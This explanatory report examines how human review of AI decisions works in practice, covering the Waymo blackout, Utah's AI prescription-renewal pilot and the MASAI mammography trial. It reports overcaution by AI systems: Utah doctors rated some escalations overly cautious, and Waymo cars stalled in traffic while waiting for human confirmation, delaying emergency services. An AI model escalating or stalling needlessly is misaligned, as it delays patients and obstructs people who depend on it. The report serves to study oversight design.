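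A hospital can test whether reviewers are checking cases properly by adding past cases with known errors to their queue. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. The planted cases should look like ordinary referrals, and the software must remove them before any answer reaches a patient's record. This test covers only the review of flagged cases, so the hospital still needs random audits of unflagged outputs.

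### How long referred cases wait

The invented service refers 650 cases a day to reviewers. At four minutes each, these take about 43 hours, which is nearly all the time its seven reviewers have. If the referrals leave out the raw data and reviewers spend another two minutes per case finding it, the total rises to 65 hours and the hospital needs ten reviewers.

Cases also wait when the staff can handle the average load. In the simple queue described earlier, with the whole staff treated as one very fast reviewer, the average time from arrival to answer is:

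hours in the system = 1 / (cases the staff can clear per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

With staff who can clear 100 cases an hour, the formula gives these results:

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to an answer | Share of cases that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | Less than 0.01% |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 0.7% |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 61% |

Above 100 arrivals an hour, the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. Real times would be somewhat longer than those in the table, because clearing 100 four-minute cases an hour takes about seven people, and each case takes four minutes even with no queue. But they would rise just as sharply near full capacity. A 30-minute deadline is realistic at 90 arrivals an hour but often missed at 95.

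Taking urgent cases first speeds them up far more than it delays the others. Suppose 95 cases arrive each hour, a fifth of them urgent. If the staff take cases in order of arrival, they finish each one an average of 12 minutes after it arrives. If they always take the next urgent case first, the average falls to 1.3 minutes for urgent cases and rises to 14.7 for the others. This works only if the software identifies urgent cases correctly, and a mistyped input can make an urgent case look routine.

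The formula assumes that one referral does not make another more likely. That assumption fails when many cases have the same cause. Suppose staff can clear 100 cases an hour and normally get 80. If 600 arrive in one hour, 500 are left at the end of it. Once arrivals return to 80, the backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour, so it takes another 25 hours to clear.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for help at the same time. A fire at a PG&E substation had cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark.

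A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the car may also ask a person for confirmation before it crosses. Waymo had set up these requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, the requests created a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the company doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the share of crossings that needed confirmation.

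The city's account includes more of the harm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarises the city supervisors' hearing of 2 March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

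The surge also delayed Waymo's answers to emergency workers who called its hotline while trying to clear the streets. City officials said one response took almost an hour. Supervisors asked how many remote staff Waymo had for each car, and the company declined to say. Without that ratio, outsiders can't calculate how large an outage its staff could handle.

Each request may have been sensible on its own, since a dark junction is an unusual case and a wrong move there could injure someone. The design failed because all the cars encountered the same unusual case at once, and a car that waits for an answer in a traffic lane is a hazard. A safer default would be to pull over after a set time without an answer, if the car can do so safely. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and suspended the service.

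Waymo told the hearing that it had built a system to rank problems by priority and had trained more hotline staff. It also says it is giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. If the cars send fewer requests, the queue will be shorter, but this also removes a human check in the conditions that led Waymo to want one. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff used to overrule the car at a dark signal, which Waymo has not published. If they almost never did, the requests added little except delay.

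In a hospital, renaming a blood test could make a model flag every patient at once. The hospital's software should group such flags by cause and send each group to one person. It should also switch to a fallback automatically when the queue is too long for reviewers to meet their deadlines.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has published how often doctors agreed with the referrals as well as the decisions of the AI system in its pilot, which states rarely do. The pilot began around the start of 2026. The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs. In the first of three phases, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

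The state released results for the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report them. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to a doctor, who judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. Per 1,000 cases, that gives:

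| The AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 | 280 |

An unneeded escalation takes up a doctor's time and makes the patient wait. In the 65 cases that the AI would have approved but the doctor did not, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Without review, those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. If the first doctor was always right, the AI escalated 193 of the 258 cases that needed a doctor, or about 75%.

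A second doctor then reviewed the disagreements about renewals and usually sided with the AI. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. By that standard, the AI escalated about 90% of the cases that needed it. But this second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it did not recheck renewals the first doctor had approved. Two doctors who each approved a random 91% of cases would produce a figure of 99%. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) notes, but the correct figure for a single doctor's judgment is 91%.

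The state's own assessment is favourable. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after launch, says that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at most. A separate team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the state considers harm to typical users unlikely.

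All of this evidence comes from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged decisions the AI had already made, which is the arrangement most open to automation bias.

### What the Utah reviewers could not see

The doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If that information leaves out a fact, the AI and both doctors can all agree and still be wrong.

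The state's policy memorandum lists what a complete health record can add to the pharmacy records. A recent blood test may show failing kidneys, or a discharge letter may show that a hospital stopped the medicine while the old prescription stayed active. According to the memorandum, such information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which the pilot covers. An emergency doctor who prescribes without the full record can at least examine the patient.

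The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nevertheless decided not to require the full record. It argues that pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without it, and that the list of permitted medicines already leaves out those that need routine laboratory monitoring. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, and requiring the record could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

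This argument is reasonable as a comparison with ordinary care, but it does not make the agreement rates better evidence of safety. An evaluator could test the effect of the missing information directly by giving independent doctors the full records for a random sample of approved renewals and counting how many decisions change.

The memorandum proposes stricter referral rules for some medicines. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new medicines that interact with them, and recent or planned procedures. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a doctor. Such a rule also gives the doctor a specific reason for the referral, which a general uncertainty score does not. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, and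 the state's slides confirm that one drug has since been removed.

A second Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, has even simpler triggers. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it escalates a case immediately if the AI detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, or signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

### How many reviews come before the AI works alone

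Reports differ on how many cases doctors must check before Doctronic's AI can send renewals without prior approval. Under the signed contract, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same number. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays reporting by Politico, gives the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic gives a similar figure.

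The contract is the better authority, so the answer is 250 patients unless the state has since changed the terms. The state can do that in writing, and a later amendment could explain the other figure.

The contract sorts its medicines into nine classes, so 250 reviews in each would come to 2,250. With 250 patients who each renew one prescription, the average class would get about 28 reviews. If doctors found no harmful error among 28 renewals, the true rate in that class could still be as high as about 10%, compared with about 1.2% if they found none among 250. A hospital that sets up a similar trial should therefore require enough reviews for each risky group of medicines, not only a total.

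To move to the second phase, Doctronic must show consistent safety as well as reach the number. Utah officials told the medical licensing board this in the Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), after the board asked for the pilot's suspension. In the second phase, the contract requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, after each renewal has gone out. Fierce Healthcare instead describes a 10% sample. In the third phase, the contract requires monthly review of 5% to 10% of renewals.

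That last sample may be too small to catch rare errors. If Doctronic processed 300 renewals a month, a 10% sample would contain 30. If 1% of renewals had a harmful error, the sample would include none of them in about three months out of four.

### Later results and the independent review

From January to September 2026, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or under 26%, according to data relayed by Nonalgorithmic. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the radio station KUER published it in October. The rate may be lower than the 72% because the 2,317 requests could include those from people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that was not on the list, while the 72% describes cases that the AI assessed. Both figures could then be correct, but the lower one would better measure how much work the system saves.

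Independent review of the pilot has been slow. The state promised to publish findings on safety, adherence, access and cost when it announced the pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Stanford Law School's summary of a March commentary found no plans for independent evaluation. The state has since started one, according to its slides and Fierce Healthcare, but neither source gives results. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also announced a network of outside evaluators and three new clinical pilots. One is another prescription-renewal service, which the state says will include third-party evaluation.

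### Routing mammograms by risk score

The Utah pilot has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients do better or worse than with ordinary renewals. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, so no mammogram was cleared by the software alone. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

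Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the number of readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then reported the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next screening round.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
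| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, while false positives stayed at about 1.5% of women. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The team had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result supports the claim that AI-supported screening is not meaningfully worse on this measure, but does not establish that it is better.

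The interval cancer count is the most useful number in the table for judging referral, because it includes errors that nobody flagged. A low score could have made a lone radiologist less careful, and cancers missed that way would tend to appear later as interval cancers. The trial found no sign of a large increase in these cancers.

The study's design makes it impossible to separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks on the images. Radiologists may have found more cancers because the software marked them, in which case a hospital that copied only the routing would save time but might not find more cancers. Some of the additional cancers may also never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the standard group, and doctors cannot reliably tell which of these would have become dangerous. But the AI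 group also had more invasive cancers, 270 compared with 217, so non-invasive cancers account for less than a third of the increase.
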